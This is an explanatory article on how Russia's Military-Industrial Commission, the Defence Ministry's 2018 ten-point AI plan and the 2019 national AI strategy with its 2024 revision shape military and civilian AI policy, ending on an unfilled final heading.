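# Russia's Military-Industrial Commission and national AI policy, from the 2018 plan to 2026

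## What the Military-Industrial Commission is and how it steers weapons development

The Military-Industrial Commission of the Russian Federation, or VPK after its Russian initials, is a standing body that coordinates the country's armed forces, ministries and arms industry. The Russian president chairs it. Its members review plans for which weapons Russia will develop and buy, and check whether the troops receive them.

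Russia makes policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in two places. The president sets a largely civilian national AI strategy by published decree, while the Military-Industrial Commission coordinates weapons development, which is mostly secret. The Commission is easy to confuse with a separate presidential commission on AI that President Vladimir Putin created in February 2026. According to Meduza's report on its members (2026), the new commission coordinates the agencies that develop and use AI.

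Writers on this subject often treat four kinds of document as interchangeable. A conference recommendation is advice that no ministry has to follow. A roadmap gives named agencies tasks and deadlines. A published strategy, signed by the president, sets goals for the whole government. An armament programme plans the development and purchase of weapons, and its text is largely classified. Russian officials and state media discuss all four, and their statements are good evidence of what someone said or ordered but poor evidence of whether the technology works.

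### From the Soviet commission to Decree 628

The Soviet leadership set up the first such commission in December 1957, under the Council of Ministers. A deputy head of the government ran it with a staff of no more than 250. The commission cleared bottlenecks in the production plan, made ministries cooperate and monitored supplies. Its decisions bound every ministry that developed or produced weapons. It disappeared with the Soviet Union in 1991.

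Later Russian governments tried to rebuild something like it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Commission on Military-Industrial Issues*, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov chaired a government commission of that name in 2000, and Deputy Prime Minister Boris Aleshin took it over in November 2003. That commission was only consultative. In March 2006 Putin created the present Commission by decree as a permanent body, headed by Sergei Ivanov, then a deputy prime minister. Its job was to supervise the state defence order, the contracts through which the state buys its weapons. However, it still worked under the government, while the Ministry of Defence and the security services answer to the president.

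On 10 September 2014, Putin issued Decree 628, which moved the Commission directly under the president. He became its chair, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin, who had led it, became his deputy. Interfax's *Putin heads military industrial committee, Rogozin becomes deputy* (2014) quoted Putin as saying that the Commission would now deal largely with import substitution (replacing foreign parts with Russian ones), which meant coordinating bodies that report to the president as well as those under the government. The Moscow Times' *Putin Tightens Grip on Russian Defense Industry* attributed the change to corruption and incompetence in the industry, which had made it hard for the Commission to get contractors to deliver on time and on budget.

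### Who sits on it

The Commission proper is a small group of very senior people. It had 19 members in early 2018, when the Ministry of Defence held its AI conference. Putin chaired it, Rogozin was deputy chairman, and Deputy Defence Minister Yury Borisov was executive secretary. The others included the ministers of defence, finance, and industry and trade, the chief of the General Staff, the heads of the security services, and the head of Rostec, the state arms conglomerate.

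The Board of the Commission is a larger working body that prepares the Commission's decisions and follows up on them. Rogozin also chaired the Board in early 2018. Its members were mostly deputy ministers, agency officials and "general designers", the chief engineers responsible for whole families of weapons. News reports often fail to distinguish the two bodies. An unnamed source "in the Board" may know a good deal about a draft but does not speak for the Commission.

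In December 2022 Putin created the post of first deputy chairman of the Commission and gave it to Dmitry Medvedev, the former president. Meduza's *Putin creates new position for Medvedev, appointing him first Deputy Chairman* (2022) reported that the holder can call meetings and set up councils and working groups within the Commission. Xinhua's *Putin revamps government body supervising Russia's defense industry* (2024) reported that in June 2024, after a government reshuffle, Putin added Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, Industry and Trade Minister Anton Alikhanov and the presidential aide Alexey Dyumin. Photographs in BTA's *Russia Military* (2025) show Belousov, Alikhanov, Medvedev and Sergei Shoigu, now secretary of the Security Council, at the meeting Putin chaired on 23 April 2025. Putin amends the membership list in Decree 628 when ministers change posts, so the June 2024 list may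 be partly out of date by late 2026.

Three other institutions share members with the Commission but do different jobs. The Ministry of Defence works out what the forces need, orders it and takes delivery. The Ministry of Industry and Trade looks after the factories. The Security Council, which the president also chairs, deals with threats and security policy in general and does not manage procurement. The Commission has no troops or production lines of its own. Its strength comes from bringing together the people who control them, under a chairman who can give them all orders.

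### How a drone would pass through the system

The example below follows an imaginary strike drone whose software picks out vehicles in its camera picture and steers towards them after the radio link fails. It presents the stages in order, but real projects skip some or run several at once.

Research on the software could begin at the Foundation for Advanced Studies, Russia's state funder of high-risk military research. Putin's Decree 603 of May 2012 (posted by the Russian Emergencies Ministry, 2022) called for "breakthrough" high-risk defence research, and a federal law on the Foundation followed that October. Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, compared the Foundation roughly with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and wrote that it works under the Commission's auspices. Its planned projects at the time included AI prototypes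 for image recognition, which the imaginary drone needs, as well as for complex data analysis and for imitating human thought. It also received tasks in the Defence Ministry's ten-point plan of March 2018. At this stage the Foundation chooses and funds the project, and the Defence Ministry is not obliged to buy even a good prototype. The Commission's influence comes through people. The Foundation's director, Andrey Grigoryev, sat on the Board in 2018 and could tell the officials who plan weapons purchases what was coming.

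For the drone to go further, the Ministry of Defence has to write a requirement stating what the drone must do, in what conditions, and how many the forces need. *Voyennaya robototekhnika* ("Military Robotics"; Khripunov, Chirov and Blagodaryashchev, 2015) says planners should study the wars they expect and the likely opponent's forces, list the tasks that call for robots, compare those tasks with what existing machines can do, and only then fix requirements and justify a programme. In practice, it reports, requirements rested mainly on expert opinion, which partly reflected departmental interests, and nobody had made a quantified case for which tasks robots should take over. The ministry decides at this stage and normally pays for the design work, but the Commission can set minimum standards that apply across projects. Its robotics group did so around 2015, according to the trade publication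 Defense Update, setting thresholds for movement, navigation and target definition that would let robots work alongside soldiers.

The drone then needs a place in the State Armament Programme. The state news agency TASS described this in December 2025 as a ten-year plan for developing, producing and maintaining weapons, which the president approves every five years; the next one covers 2027 to 2036. The Ministry of Defence drafts it. electronics.ru's *Otraslevye prioritety na perspektivu* ("Industry priorities for the future") reports that the ministry's board discussed the 2017 draft in April, and that in May it was to go to the Board of the Commission, which would put it before the president. Putin therefore makes the decision, but the draft goes through the Board just before it reaches him, and members can argue there for or against the drone. The government also has a say, because the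 money comes from the federal budget. TASS's *Russia has no intention to enter into new arms race* (2014) reported that Putin told the government that year to submit balanced funding proposals for the programme then in preparation.

A project can wait a long time at this stage. Officials first planned the state armament programme for 2016 to 2025, then for 2018 to 2025. *Russia's New State Armament Programme* (Connolly and Boulègue, 2018) described a version running to 2027 as newly approved in May 2018.

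The last step is a contract under the state defence order. The Ministry of Defence signs it with a manufacturer and pays from the defence budget, while the Ministry of Industry and Trade deals with any shortage of machine tools or chips at the factory. The Commission supervises how the order is shared out and whether contractors fulfil it. It issues instructions and follows up on them at later sessions. In April 2025, Putin put on the agenda a review of earlier instructions about supplying troops with the weapons they need most, according to the Kremlin transcript, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025). At another session, on the ground forces, he asked what had become of a council of chief designers that members had discussed the year before, TASS reported.

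The war in Ukraine has opened other routes for equipment to reach the forces. Belousov said in April 2025 that industry and volunteer organisations had delivered several hundred ground robots to the forces in 2024, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). Equipment from volunteers presumably never passed through an armament programme.

### AI in the Commission's statements before 2018

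The best-known statement dates from 28 March 2017, about a year before the Ministry of Defence's conference. The Board had just discussed the draft armament programme, and an unnamed source on it spoke to the state news agency TASS. The opening line of TASS's report said that serial production of weapons based on artificial intelligence would be a priority of the new programme. The source's quoted words, however, refer to the serial purchase and production of "intelligence-designed armaments", which looks like a clumsy translation. The headline, *Russia's new state armament program may focus on autonomous weapons* (2017), went further than the opening line.

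A missile that recognises the outline of a ship uses a form of AI, but it is not autonomous in the strong sense, because a person, not the missile, selected the target. Other officials describing the same programme used vaguer terms. Borisov spoke of "smart weapons systems" in April 2017, according to Al Defaiya's *Russia Reveals 2018-2025 Armaments Program* (2017), and Rogozin told Russian television about "intelligent weapons", as UAWire's *Kremlin: Russian Army will be equipped with new 'intelligent weapons' by 2025* reported. All of them probably meant the broad class of weapons that English speakers call smart. The Russian wording of the March statement would help to settle this, but no Russian original has turned up.

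TASS reported that the source also named nine other areas under discussion, including nuclear forces, electronic warfare and transport aircraft. Drones and "robotized strike complexes" were separate items on that list. The source was describing a draft. The programme Putin later approved had a different end date and a largely secret text, so the public record cannot show whether the priority survived.

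Earlier remarks from people around the Commission focused more on robots than on AI. Rogozin said in 2014 that robotics would be a top priority of the next armament programme. In a speech in Voronezh, he said the aim was to get people out of the lethal zone, according to Interfax's *State's 2025 armament program to prioritize new models*. Igor Denisov, deputy head of the Foundation for Advanced Studies, went a little further in a radio interview in October 2015. His definition of robots, cited in Thomas's *Russian Robotics* (2021), covered remote-controlled platforms and also machines that make decisions automatically, including with incomplete knowledge of their surroundings.

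### The 30% robotics target

No publicly known Commission document sets a target of making 30% of Russia's military equipment robotic by 2025, though writers on Russian military AI often attribute that target to the Commission.

A Defense Update article states that about 30% of Russian "combat power" would consist of remotely controlled and robotic platforms within ten years, and that the "Russian Military Industrial Committee" had approved the programme. The article cites no document, gives no approval date and names no official. It appeared no later than 4 January 2016, when the blog The Dragon's Tales reposted it as *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016).

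Russian accounts point to the Ministry of Defence instead. In December 2014 Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that the ministry had approved a programme for advanced military robotics to 2025 and formed its own robotics commission under Shoigu, then defence minister. Al Defaiya's report of the interview, *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014), gives no percentage. A year later, Khripunov and colleagues listed the same programme alongside a ministry concept for using military robots up to 2030.

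The figure was linked to the armed forces in March 2017. The Sputnik report *Metal Warriors* (2017) described a concept for developing and using combat robots, due for completion by 2025, under which the robots' share of military equipment "should reach 30 percent in the next eight years". Later that year, S. Popov (not the deputy minister) gave the same share and date in *Armeyskiy Sbornik*, an army journal, as Thomas notes. Most likely, the target was part of the ministry's planning and foreign writers attributed it to the wrong commission. They could easily have confused the two commissions, since both were working on military robots at the time, but this explanation remains a guess without the text of the concept.

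A very similar figure also circulated in Russia as a US forecast. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Russian specialist who wrote in 2016 that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030.

Nobody can say whether Russia met the target, because one version of it measures combat power, another all military equipment, and a third the army's weapons and hardware. Several hundred ground robots in a year is a small number compared with an army's stock of vehicles, but if every small quadcopter counts as a robot, the share could already be well above 30%.

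## The March 2018 Ministry of Defence conference and its ten-point plan

In March 2018 the Ministry of Defence held a conference called "Artificial Intelligence: Problems and Ways to Solve Them" with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body. The conference covered AI more broadly than the Ministry of Defence's robotics programmes had. Afterwards defence officials released a plan of ten recommendations, which later writers often call Russia's 2018 AI roadmap.

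### Why the ministry held it

Six months earlier, on 1 September 2017, Putin had told students in Yaroslavl that "whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world". Nocetti (2020), in *The Outsider*, treats the remark as hyperbole, prompted by rapid advances in machine learning. Some observers at the time took it as a hint that Russia had made secret breakthroughs, but Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, thought it showed that Putin knew Russia was behind. Bendett put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at probably around 700 million roubles ($12.5 million), while American and Chinese companies were spending billions.

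In July 2018 Bendett, an outside analyst, suggested that the ministry's leaders hoped to use better organisation to compete with rivals they could not outspend. This interpretation fits the plan quite well, because six of the ten points propose a new institution or system.

Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu called in March for civilian and military designers to work together on AI to counter threats to Russia's "technological and economic security". His deputy, Yury Borisov, told the conference that AI would help Russia prevail in cyberspace and win information wars, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia to develop national AI roadmap in 2019*. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, adds that participants linked a state's leading role in the world to its information technology, above all to software that analyses data and supports decisions at various levels of government. The reported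 remarks therefore mostly concerned information and headquarters work, and barely covered the mass production of AI-based weapons, which the source on the Commission's Board had discussed with TASS a year earlier.

### The ten points

Zysk cites the ministry's conference web page as the source for her list of the recommendations. Her list closely matches Bendett's but omits the eighth point, on compliance. The first three columns below follow Bendett's version, which also names the bodies responsible for each point.

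| Point | Responsible bodies | Proposed product | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consortium | Academy of Sciences, with the ministries of defence, education and science, and industry and trade | A consortium on AI and big data, an idea from Moscow State University and the Academy's informatics centre | A looser coordinating council, November 2018 |
| 2. Fund | The same four | A Fund for Analytical Algorithms and Programs, to provide expertise on automated systems | No known outcome |
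| 3. Training | Ministry of Education and Science, with the Academy and the Ministry of Defence | Proposals for a state system to train and retrain AI specialists | Separate training measures; no single system known |
| 4. Era laboratory | Ministry of Defence, with the Federal Agency for Scientific Organisations, Moscow State University and the informatics centre | An AI laboratory at the Era military research campus | Laboratory set up in September 2019 |
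| 5. National centre | Academy and Foundation for Advanced Studies | Proposals for a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence | A government centre in 2022; no proven link to the plan |
| 6. Monitoring | Ministries of defence and of education and science, with the Academy | Research on AI trends and foreign work, including social effects | An older defence directorate watches foreign technology; no separate AI study known |
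| 7. War games | Ministry of Defence | Games on how AI changes tactical, operational and strategic warfare | No known outcome |
| 8. Compliance | Foundation for Advanced Studies, with the Academy, the Ministry of Education and Science and the Federal Agency for Scientific Organisations | Proposals for a system to check AI technologies against set requirements | Certification rules still needed an overhaul in 2025 |
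| 9. Forums | "Interested" federal agencies | Discussion of the proposals at two forums in August 2018 | No known record of the discussion |
| 10. Annual conference | Ministries of defence and of education and science, with the Academy | A yearly AI conference | Regular AI sessions at Patriot Park; no known yearly conference by the same hosts |

Zysk writes that several of the recommendations were later carried out but does not say which. Only the Era laboratory closely matches what the plan proposed.

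### What came of them

Era is a military "technopolis" at Anapa, on the Black Sea coast, where soldiers, scientists and companies are supposed to work together. The project predated the plan. A photograph published by Realnoe Vremya shows Putin and Shoigu inspecting a model of the campus in February 2018. Putin signed a decree creating it, dated 25 June 2018 and published on the official legal portal, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia to set up military technopolis near Crimea*. Bendett reported that by July the ministry was already sending soldiers from its science detachments to work there and expected to finish building by 2020.

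The AI laboratory followed in September 2019. It is hard to say what it has achieved, partly because AI is not a separate activity at Era. According to Zysk, Andrei Morozov, the campus's deputy head for science and education, described AI as a means, not an end, and as present in almost all of Era's research. The inventory of Russian military systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) includes one small reconnaissance quadcopter that Era developed with the firm Detsima. It was still a prototype, and the inventory does not link it to the AI laboratory. Era's 2023 recruiting leaflet advertises a testing laboratory for informatics and computing, with its own company of soldier-researchers, but this may or may not be the unit founded in 2019.

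On 22 November 2018 Moscow State University and the Academy's informatics centre, which had proposed the consortium, agreed with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology to create a council on "digital intelligent technologies". The council could request information about the partners' programmes and suggest joint work, but it was not a legal entity, and the partners took on no financial obligations to each other. No ministry was a party to the agreement. To justify the council, the partners cited government decisions of 2016 and 2017 on the National Technology Initiative, a civilian programme, and did not mention the conference.

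An AI consortium already existed by then. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology had set up an AI centre under the same civilian programme on 31 January 2018, before the conference. The centre's own presentation lists more than 30 consortium members, including Sberbank, Russian Railways and the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey, and gives the centre's 2018 income as 457 million roubles. Civilian money had paid for much of what the first point proposed, and the council of November 2018 was mainly a way to keep two grant-funded centres from duplicating each other's work.

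Bendett expected the national centre to become a Russian equivalent of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which the US military was then creating to bring its AI projects together. The government opened a similarly named national AI centre in September 2022, but that centre helps carry out the civilian AI strategy. No published source shows that the Foundation and the Academy ever submitted the proposals the plan called for.

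The best evidence on training comes from inside one of the institutions that the plan names. Zatsarinny and Ivanov, who work at the Academy's informatics centre, list training specialists among five key problems for military AI in *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* (2025). They also report that Putin instructed the government in 2024 to increase the number of state-funded university places in AI. Russia has many training programmes, but seven years after the conference Zatsarinny and Ivanov still considered training a key problem.

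The compliance system matters because an inspector cannot predict from a neural network's code how it will react to an unfamiliar target. The network's behaviour depends on its structure and training data, whereas conventional weapons software follows rules that programmers wrote in advance and an inspector can check. Zatsarinny and Ivanov conclude that putting AI into military equipment requires radically revising Russia's standards, certification procedures and safety assessments. They also want test ranges, simulators and carefully selected data sets. In March 2018 the Foundation proposed that the ministry standardise AI work in four areas: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and support for weapons over their service life. Bendett reported those proposals that spring. It is unknown whether they led to binding standards, but the 2025 complaint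 makes it unlikely that Russia has an adequate system.

The ministry had created a directorate for innovative research in February 2013, and its duties, according to Zysk, already included monitoring new technology in Russia and abroad. At most, the sixth point would have added a specific focus on AI and its effects on society.

The plan called for a series of war games to work out how AI would change the way wars are fought. These are different from exercises that use AI equipment, such as a 2019 drill of the Caspian Fleet. In that drill, air, land and sea forces shared data on targets through a command system that, according to Russian press reports, contained elements of AI. Edmonds and colleagues describe it as an example of the military using its new command network. The ministry may have held the war games in the plan without announcing them.

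The events named in the last two points, the Army-2018 forum and National Security Week, took place after Bendett's article appeared, and no known account of them mentions the ten proposals. Zatsarinny and Ivanov describe regular sessions on military AI at Patriot Park, the ministry's exhibition site near Moscow, chaired by Igor Sokolov, the academician who led the informatics centre in 2018. So the discussion continued with some of the same people, but probably as part of larger events.

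### Recommendation or roadmap?

In July 2018 Bendett wrote that the plan "isn't yet an official roadmap". Six months later Bendett (2019), in *Russia*, called it a "draft AI roadmap", although he reported no decision that had changed its status. He described the conference's output as a draft roadmap, a list of suggested partnerships and notes on research steps, apparently meaning a single document. Realnoe Vremya, citing the American site Nextgov, reported that the conference had produced a list of partnerships "besides the draft roadmap". Its account thus split one set of recommendations into two documents, one of them more official than anything the ministry is known to have released.

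The plan is worded as a recommendation. Under five of the ten points, agencies need only consider something or prepare proposals, and under another they are to "intensify efforts". The only date is August 2018, for the two forums. A binding roadmap would have included a deadline for each task and named who had to report on it. It would also have needed money, since a recommendation gave the Academy none for a new fund or centre.

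The biggest obstacle was probably legal. The Ministry of Defence can give orders to its own directorates and the Era campus, but not to the Ministry of Education and Science. Binding both ministries required a presidential decree, a government order or an instruction from the president as chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission. Era had a presidential decree, but no comparable act is known for the plan as a whole. This probably explains why the Era laboratory is the clearest success, since the Ministry of Defence already had the site and staff and could carry out the recommendation itself.

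Sokolov, whose centre had a part in two of the ten points, also seems not to have regarded the plan as a national roadmap. In a slide presentation on AI and the Russian economy, apparently from 2018, he listed the programmes behind Russia's AI development, including the 2016 science and technology strategy, the Digital Economy programme of July 2017 and a presidential decree of May 2018. He left out the ten-point plan. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because his subject was the civilian economy.

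The government did later commission an AI roadmap. In October 2018 it revised its plan for digital technologies in 2019 to 2021. According to Bendett, the new version appeared to provide $287 million for research centres and start-ups, $145 million for products and platforms, and another $287 million for technology that was nearly ready. Those sums covered digital technology in general, not only AI. A team under German Gref, the head of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, finished the AI roadmap in October 2019. According to Zysk, it divided AI into component technologies and gave dates for moving each from research to development and then to the market. It also listed obstacles and ways to overcome them.

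The organisations that Bendett says wrote that roadmap are mostly civilian, including the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the mobile operator MTS, a state venture fund and several universities and institutes. The Ministry of Defence does not appear publicly among them. Only the Foundation for Advanced Studies and the Academy took part in both the roadmap and the ten points. This suggests some exchange of ideas but is far from enough to show that the ten points were a first draft of the roadmap, although Bendett's phrase encourages that reading.

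### Was the Commission directing AI policy?

Some facts suggest that the Military-Industrial Commission was behind the plan. Borisov, who spoke about information wars at the conference, also managed the Commission's business as its executive secretary. The Foundation for Advanced Studies, whose director sat on the Commission's Board, received two of the ten tasks.

Oleg Martyanov also links the two bodies. The programme for a June 2018 robotics conference held by the St Petersburg institute TsNII RTK lists him as a member of the Board and head of one of the Commission's interdepartmental working groups. By 2020 he was running the Foundation's robotics centre, which led the work on an experimental ground robot called Marker, as Edmonds and colleagues report.

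The Commission has no task in the plan and was not one of the conference's hosts. The Ministry of Defence and the Academy each appear in seven of the ten points, and the Ministry of Education and Science appears in six. The Foundation appears in only two, both shared with the Academy, and its only task in each is to prepare proposals. The Commission had a much stronger way to direct the work if it had wanted to, because its chairman could have given instructions to every agency on the list.

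Borisov's two posts are only weak evidence that the Commission directed the initiative. As the deputy minister responsible for armaments, he was an obvious speaker for a defence ministry conference regardless of his other post. He could have told the Commission about the plan or told the conference what the Commission wanted, but his position does not show which, if either, he did. Most of the Commission's decisions are secret, so it may have issued an unpublished instruction. The public evidence, though, suggests that the Ministry of Defence led the initiative with the Academy as its main partner, and that the Commission had influence mainly through people who held more than one job.

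### The missing private companies

Bendett's main criticism in July 2018 was that the plan had no concrete proposals for bringing in private companies and their expertise. He acknowledged that some might be implied in the points on training and on Era, but he expected government bodies to take the lead. He wondered whether officials mostly wanted a comfortable position for themselves in a fast-changing field.

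The ministry is not known to have answered him. The armed forces were willing to use private firms in work outside the plan, some of which Bendett had described that spring. The United Instrument-Making Corporation, a military-related company, was leading a three-year-old project on AI and data analysis that included more than 30 private firms. The ministry had also announced a competition for designers of robotics technology, with particular attention to machine vision and machine learning. In both cases, however, a state body chose the work and the companies joined on its terms, which is quite close to Bendett's complaint.

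Later assessments mostly support him. Edmonds and colleagues found in 2021 that state-owned companies led Russian AI and that neglecting private initiative could hurt it in future. Bendett co-wrote that study, so it is not an independent check. Nocetti separately reached a related conclusion, that the authorities had handed large parts of AI development to the armed forces and the defence industry. In November 2019 the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru joined a national AI alliance led by Sberbank.

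## The 2019 national AI strategy and its 2024 revision

In early 2019 Putin instructed the government to draw up a national AI strategy with Sberbank, the state-controlled bank run by Gref. The assignment moved AI policy away from the Ministry of Defence and the Academy of Sciences, which had the largest roles in the ten-point plan. Putin approved the strategy by Decree 490 on 10 October 2019. It runs to 2030 and, unlike that plan, binds the government.

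Several of the ten points have counterparts in the strategy. It includes training for AI specialists, a system for checking AI products against standards, and research to forecast how the technology and its social effects will develop. An association of companies and research bodies roughly corresponds to the proposed consortium. The strategy omits the Era laboratory, the war games, the fund for algorithms and the national centre. The overlap is weak evidence that any of the strategy came from the Ministry of Defence, because almost any national AI plan would cover training and standards. More than 30 countries already had such strategies, according to a Russian economy ministry web page that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Development of Artificial Intelligence*.

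### What Decree 490 contains

*On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the decree in CSET's translation, defines AI as technology that can "simulate human cognitive functions", such as learning by itself and solving problems without a preset algorithm. On specific tasks, the results must be at least comparable to those of human thought. The definition also includes the supporting infrastructure, software and data services, so it is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a medical scanner or a missile seeker.

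The strategy groups its measures into six areas.

| Area | Main measures | Goal for 2024 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Long-term support, interdisciplinary projects, access to computing | Significantly more articles, citations, registered results and solutions in use | No separate goal |
| Software | Open-source libraries, simpler rules for pilot projects | Russian open-source libraries in use worldwide | Russian developers among the world leaders |
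| Data | Common rules for collecting and labelling data, public platforms | Datasets available to Russian organisations | Enough published data for all urgent tasks |
| Hardware | Support for Russian processors, data centres with preferential access for researchers | Russian processors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones | Wide use of Russian processors at home and abroad |
| People | Courses at every level of education, recruitment from abroad | Significantly more specialists | No shortage of specialists |
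| Regulation | Access to data, simplified testing, standards, ethical rules | Necessary legal conditions in place | A flexible regulatory system |

CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) criticised the strategy's vague metrics, lack of a budget and unclear division of responsibility. The text bears this out, since none of the 2024 goals includes a figure. The research goal, for example, is only a "significant increase" in articles, citations, registered results and solutions in use. The government was to set indicators and target values later, in an action plan. The hardware goal is much more definite but was the least realistic, because it gave Russian chip designers about five years to catch up with the best in the world.

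To carry out the strategy, Putin ordered the government to amend its Digital Economy programme by 15 December 2019 to include a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence". The government also had to report to him on progress every year and set aside money in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. The project's passport, a planning document that names its managers and dates, is attached to minutes of 27 August 2020, more than eight months after the deadline. The project ran from January 2021 to December 2024. *National strategy*, on Russia's national AI portal, lists its funding as 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources. The budget share was about $260 million at the exchange rate of early 2024.

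The Ministry of Economic Development was the lead ministry. It presented the policy on its web page, and one of its deputy ministers, Oksana Tarasenko, headed the federal project under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko. The OECD's *National Strategy for AI Development* instead lists the Ministry of Digital Development and the government as a whole as responsible. The strategy names no lead ministry and leaves coordination to a government commission on digital development, so the confusion is understandable. An early management plan put Gref and the economy minister, Maxim Oreshkin, at the head of that commission's AI subcommission. The Ministry of Defence had no named role.

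### What changed in February 2024

The 2019 strategy required the president to amend it every three years, so a revision was due in October 2022. Putin told his administration to draft one with the government and the Sberbank-led AI alliance, according to the national AI portal's *Regulatory* page. In November 2023 he said the new edition would above all broaden research on generative AI and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. On 15 February 2024 he signed Decree 124, which contained about 40 pages of amendments.

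DataGuidance, a legal information service, listed "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model", "strong artificial intelligence" and "dataset" among the new definitions. Only some of these ideas were new, since the 2019 strategy already defined a dataset and described strong AI as a system that can, like a person, solve various problems, think and adapt. The definition of AI also changed slightly. The later wording, quoted in a presentation on CNews (2025), no longer mentions self-learning and allows for results that exceed those of human thought.

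The revision also gave a much gloomier account of Russia's position. The 2019 strategy praised the country's mathematics teaching and internet access, and complained that a few leading companies were putting up barriers in the world market. The 2024 text blames "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", meaning sanctions, along with other market changes in 2022 and 2023. TASS reported that the resulting problems included too little data-processing capacity, weak domestic AI products and a lack of skilled people. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) adds dependence on imported hardware, slow adoption by government, poor data and legal barriers.

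Decree 124 sets the numerical targets that CSET had found missing in 2019. Annual sales of services for developing and using AI are to rise from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion in 2030. The number of university graduates specialising in AI is to grow from 3,000 to 15,500 a year, and public trust in AI from 55% to 80%. Officials expected the strategy to add up to 11.2 trillion roubles to the economy, a figure that the Institute of the Information Society (2024) repeated in a note on a government planning session. This gain is nearly 190 times the sales target, so it must come mostly from savings and growth in the industries that use AI. It is much harder to check than the number of graduates.

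Putin also set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for adding AI to the "data economy" national project, which replaced the Digital Economy programme. Werner reports that federal agencies must now follow the strategy when they write their own plans, while regional and local governments are only advised to. State companies are supposed to include AI in their corporate strategies. *Legal Regulation of AI* (mednet.ru, 2024) shows that the yearly report to the president and the budget allocations remained.

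### National security without defence

Both versions address security. Paragraph 23 of the 2019 strategy lists "ensuring national security and rule of law" among the goals of AI development, along with prosperity and competitiveness. However, none of the six areas contains a measure for the armed forces, and the words "military", "defence" and "weapon" do not appear in CSET's translation.

Some of the strategy's clauses make sense only for civilian uses of AI. Paragraph 19 forbids using AI for "intentionally inflicting harm on individuals and legal entities". If that rule covered the military, a ministry could hardly buy an AI-guided missile. The Russian text has "citizens" where the translation has "individuals", which might limit the ban to harming Russians, but even then it would not be a rule about weapons. Paragraph 49 allows state bodies to hand some decisions to AI systems, except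 in functions "aimed at ensuring the safety of the public and the nation". This exception leaves security work out of the permission but does not ban autonomous weapons. The same paragraph includes a promise to remove obstacles to exporting "civilian products" made with AI, which suggests that military products were knowingly left to other rules.

The term "dual use", for technology with both civilian and military applications, is also absent, though the strategy covers many such technologies. One research priority is to model collective decision-making in nature, "such as a bee swarm or an ant hill", and the results could help a group of drones divide up targets. The strategy also lists robotics and unmanned transport as "related areas" of AI.

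The 2024 revision puts more emphasis on security than the 2019 strategy did. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the National Security System* (2025), a report from Moscow's Kutafin law university, reviews the amended clauses. Paragraph 23 still names national security as a goal, and paragraph 19 still forbids intentional harm. A new clause in paragraph 24 requires "trusted" AI wherever the use of AI could damage Russia's security. An addition to paragraph 17 covers foreign restrictions on microelectronics and on hiring specialists, and the risk of depending on unreliable suppliers.

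The clause on trusted AI probably does not bring defence into the strategy, even though weapons bear on Russia's security. According to the wording in a presentation on ib-bank.ru, trusted technologies must rule out harm to people and damage to the interests of society and the state, a standard no weapon could meet. The Kutafin authors connect the requirement with cyberattacks on critical information infrastructure, which is probably close to what the drafters meant.

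They also write that the strategy contains nothing on the use of AI in defence. This is fairly good evidence that the 2024 revision, like the original, omits the subject, because they cite clauses that appeared only in 2024 and had every reason to quote a defence clause in arguing that AI matters to national security. CSET noted in 2019 that the first version did not directly mention defence uses.

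### Why the defence chapter is missing

No Russian official is known to have explained the omission.

The strategy may omit military AI because military plans belong in classified documents, but secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. In a June 2026 lecture at the Interior Ministry's academy, Zatsarinny says that decisions on military AI go through the Military-Industrial Commission and the State Armament Programme, though he does not offer this as the reason for the omission. He also notes that a draft AI law published in March 2026 excluded defence and security, which suggests that officials routinely keep civilian and military AI apart. Even so, a government can publish general aims without revealing any programme, as the Pentagon did with its AI adoption strategy in 2023, and the Russian Ministry of Defence itself released the ten points.

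Another possibility is that the drafters wrote about what they knew. Bendett's list of the mostly civilian organisations behind the 2019 AI roadmap supports this, although he was not explaining why the strategy leaves out defence. Some of the text reads as if a bank wrote it, with uses for AI that include raising customers' "loyalty and satisfaction", sending them personal offers and planning staff schedules. This explanation fits the tone of the 2019 document well. It fits the 2024 revision less well, because Putin's administration led the drafting, Russia had been fighting a full-scale war for two years, and a page on defence would have been easy to add.

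Russia may also have wanted to avoid frightening off foreign partners. No named analyst is known to have made this case in detail, but the goals in the 2019 text support it. They included recruiting leading foreign specialists, joining international projects and winning a significant share of the world market. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Russian AI Policies* (2022) describes later policies to attract foreign investment and talent. A chapter on weapons would have made these goals harder to achieve, particularly with Western companies worried about sanctions. By 2024 Russia could no longer attract most of those companies, and the revision included complaints about "unfriendly" countries. International cooperation was still among its tasks, so Russia may still have wanted to reassure other partners, but this motive must have been weaker.

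Only the existence of a separate military channel explains why both the 2019 strategy and the 2024 revision left out defence. In 2019, Sberbank's authorship and the hope of foreign money probably made the omission easier, and neither the bank nor the economy ministry had much reason to ask for defence to be included.

### What the armed forces can take from a civilian strategy

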